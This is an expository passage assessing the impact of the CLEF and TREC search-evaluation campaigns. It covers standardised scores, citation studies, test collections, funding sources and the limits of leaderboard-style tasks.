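| Standardised score, first year | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Average precision, second year | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Standardised score, second year | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.84 |

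The standardised scores are identical, even though every system improved a lot. A high standardised score therefore shows that a run was well ahead of other runs from the same year, but not that it would beat runs from an earlier year.

Ferro and Silvello report a generally positive trend for systems that search in one language, with ups and downs from year to year. The best scores in their summary, for five languages in CLEF's main text-search task, show mostly ups and downs:

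| Language | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.831 | 0.686 | 0.689 | 0.733 | | | |
| French | 0.695 | 0.691 | 0.826 | 0.676 | 0.678 | 0.718 | 0.699 |
| Italian | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.735 | 0.680 | | | |
| Spanish | | 0.740 | 0.807 | 0.702 | | | |
| Dutch | | 0.684 | 0.713 | 0.723 | | | |

The median score did not clearly rise in any of the five languages between the first year and the last, which is unsurprising because the method keeps the median near 0.5. Ferro and Silvello suggest that teams tune established techniques in a task's early years and then try riskier ones, which can lower scores for a time. Alternatively, other teams may have copied the leader's methods and caught up. That would lower the best standardised score, even though helping teams catch up is one of a campaign's aims.

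They also found that scores usually peak by a task's third year, which supports CLEF's habit of running a task for about three years. All five languages in the table fit this pattern, but Spanish and Dutch had only three editions, so their scores could not have peaked later.

The strongest gains in recent years were in bilingual search, where the query and the documents are in different languages. Ferro and Silvello think better dictionaries and translation tools were probably responsible. They also report that multilingual systems did about as well as those working in one language, and that the best multilingual run had the highest standardised score of all, 0.851. But if each run was compared only with others in its own task, that score shows only that the run was far ahead of other multilingual systems. To find out whether a French speaker searching English documents would get results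 as good as an English speaker's, researchers would need to compare the original scores of both kinds of system on the same documents and queries.

The study shows more about how teams competed within each CLEF task, but it does not establish how much CLEF improved search in European languages.

### What citations count

A third approach counts how often other papers cite a campaign's publications. Tsikrika, Larsen and colleagues (2013), in *The Scholarly Impact of CLEF (2000–2009)*, collected citations to the 873 papers in CLEF's first ten volumes of proceedings. The total depended heavily on the database:

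| | Google Scholar | Scopus |
|---|---|---|
| Total citations | 9,137 | 905 |
| Average per paper | 10.47 | 1.04 |

Scopus left out the first two volumes but still covered 92% of the papers, so missing papers account for little of the tenfold gap. Google Scholar counts citations from far more kinds of publication. It can also merge two papers with similar titles or list one paper twice, and Tsikrika and colleagues corrected such errors by hand where they could.

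The most-cited quarter of the papers received 72% of the citations, and the least-cited quarter received 1.5%. The overview papers that organisers write for each lab were cited especially often. Authors who use a lab's data normally cite its overview, so many of those citations probably reflect use of the data rather than interest in any team's method. The study may understate CLEF's influence because it left out the working notes, where most teams describe their systems, and later papers by researchers who used CLEF data elsewhere.

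Comparisons between campaigns are even less certain. TH Köln's call for a student thesis, *Scholarly Impact of CLEF and TREC compared*, gives CLEF a citation rate three times TREC's. Yet in 2019 Ferro found about 53,000 Google Scholar results each for "CLEF evaluation" and "TREC evaluation". CLEF publishes peer-reviewed proceedings, while TREC's notebook papers are not reviewed, and authors may cite the two kinds of paper differently.

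Citations also cannot show whether a campaign measured the right thing or whether systems got better. A paper that reports an improvement over a weak baseline on a TREC collection adds to TREC's citation count, even if the improvement disappears when the same method is added to a stronger system.

### Outputs that no leaderboard records

Many of the campaigns' most useful products, such as test collections and scoring scripts, do not appear in rankings. According to Rowe and colleagues, the largest test collection in common use before TREC had about 12,000 documents, while the first TREC collection had about 750,000. Nearly half the survey's American respondents had used TREC collections for tasks that TREC never set, and 71% had applied its evaluation methods to other data. NIST points out in its slides that TREC's collections and scoring scripts reach far more people than those on the participating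 teams.

CLEF did similar work for languages that had received little attention. Its main text collection grew to cover 14 European languages, and it ran tasks in Persian. In 2006 and 2007, teams tested systems that searched English documents with queries in Hindi, Telugu and Oromo, a language spoken mainly in Ethiopia. Ferro credits the campaigns with producing language resources that are useful for many kinds of text processing. These may be CLEF's clearest achievement, since companies had little commercial reason to build them for small languages. CLEF also stored its runs in a shared database, which Ferro and Silvello needed for their study of ten years of scores.

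The campaigns also spread knowledge of what doesn't work. A representative of a fairly large search company told RTI that TREC's workshops and papers had helped the company avoid several lines of research that others had found unpromising. Academics said that without TREC they would have repeated failed experiments. Much of this knowledge is in the system papers rather than in the score tables. Since 2015, CLEF's organisers have been able to nominate the best papers from their labs for review at the next year's conference, which accepted five in 2025.

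TREC's effect on training is harder to measure. Of the 61 academics in the survey, 84% believed that taking part in TREC workshops had improved their graduate students' job prospects, and 67% believed that TREC had led more people to study for advanced degrees in the field. These figures are the opinions of people who teach the subject, not employment data. A researcher at a web search company said that people who have used TREC's resources arrive with hands-on experience of search systems.

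Other organisers have copied the format. Japan's NTCIR began in 1999 and India's FIRE in 2008. CLEF's video lab became MediaEval, a separate campaign on multimedia.

CLEF 2025 drew a record 254 attendees, which shows that many researchers find the campaign worth their time. Turnout also depends on the number of labs, the location and travel budgets, so it doesn't show that the labs' data are sound or that the systems are good. Attendance was less international than the labs' subjects. Europeans made up 71% of participants, and Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues count only eight people from South America, Oceania and Africa together.

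### Who pays, and for which tasks

The survey's cost figures show how much TREC has depended on a few American agencies. Between 1991 and 2009, in 2009 dollars, its funding came from these sources:

| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| NIST | $11.2 million |
| Other government agencies, including the National Security Agency and the CIA | $10.1 million |
| DARPA | $5.9 million |
| Organisations outside government | $1.9 million |

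More than half the money came from agencies that could withdraw it when their priorities changed. The "other agencies" gave $1.3 million in 2006 but only $75,000 in 2009, when NIST's share was three times its 2006 level. Such sponsors may also prefer tasks that serve their own work, though we cannot tell from the cost figures whether they influenced the choice of tracks.

CLEF depends more on unpaid work. A European research project supported it from 2010 to 2013, and since 2014 it has relied on volunteers and the CLEF Association's membership fees. When organisers do this work in paid hours, their employers bear part of the cost, but it appears in no campaign budget. The workload has also grown. In 2019 CLEF allowed at most ten labs a year to avoid spreading its activities too thinly, but in 2026 it had 16. According to its *Preface*, CLEF now assigns mentors to newcomers who want to propose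 a lab, which may help spread the work among more people.

Another, less visible drawback is that tasks with a fixed answer key can draw effort away from questions that are harder to score. TREC's survey gives mixed evidence. Among people who had used each track's resources, 77% rated ad hoc search very important to their research, compared with 26% for the interactive track, which studied people using search systems. Data from experiments with live users are harder for others to reuse. But only 16% gave that rating to the spam track, where scoring is simple, so ease of scoring doesn't fully explain the ratings.

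CLEF's selection rules may also encourage simple tasks, since reviewers consider how many teams a lab is likely to attract, and a task that requires only a single output file is easy to enter. CLEF has still tried harder designs. Its Living Labs let researchers test rankings on the users of real websites, but ran only in 2015 and 2016. NewsREEL, which tested news recommendations on a commercial system, ran from 2014 to 2017.

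TREC's plans run to 2027, although it had three fewer tracks in 2026 than in 2025. The cost breakdown by Rowe and colleagues ends in 2009, so it does not show how much TREC now depends on other agencies.

The CLEF Initiative reports that it reorganised in 2026 and updated its legal framework. Two co-chairs now lead the steering committee, which Ferro had chaired since 2011. CLEF had already invited universities to bid by December 2025 to host the 2028 conference. Even with a host, each lab still needs volunteers to build its data and judge the results.
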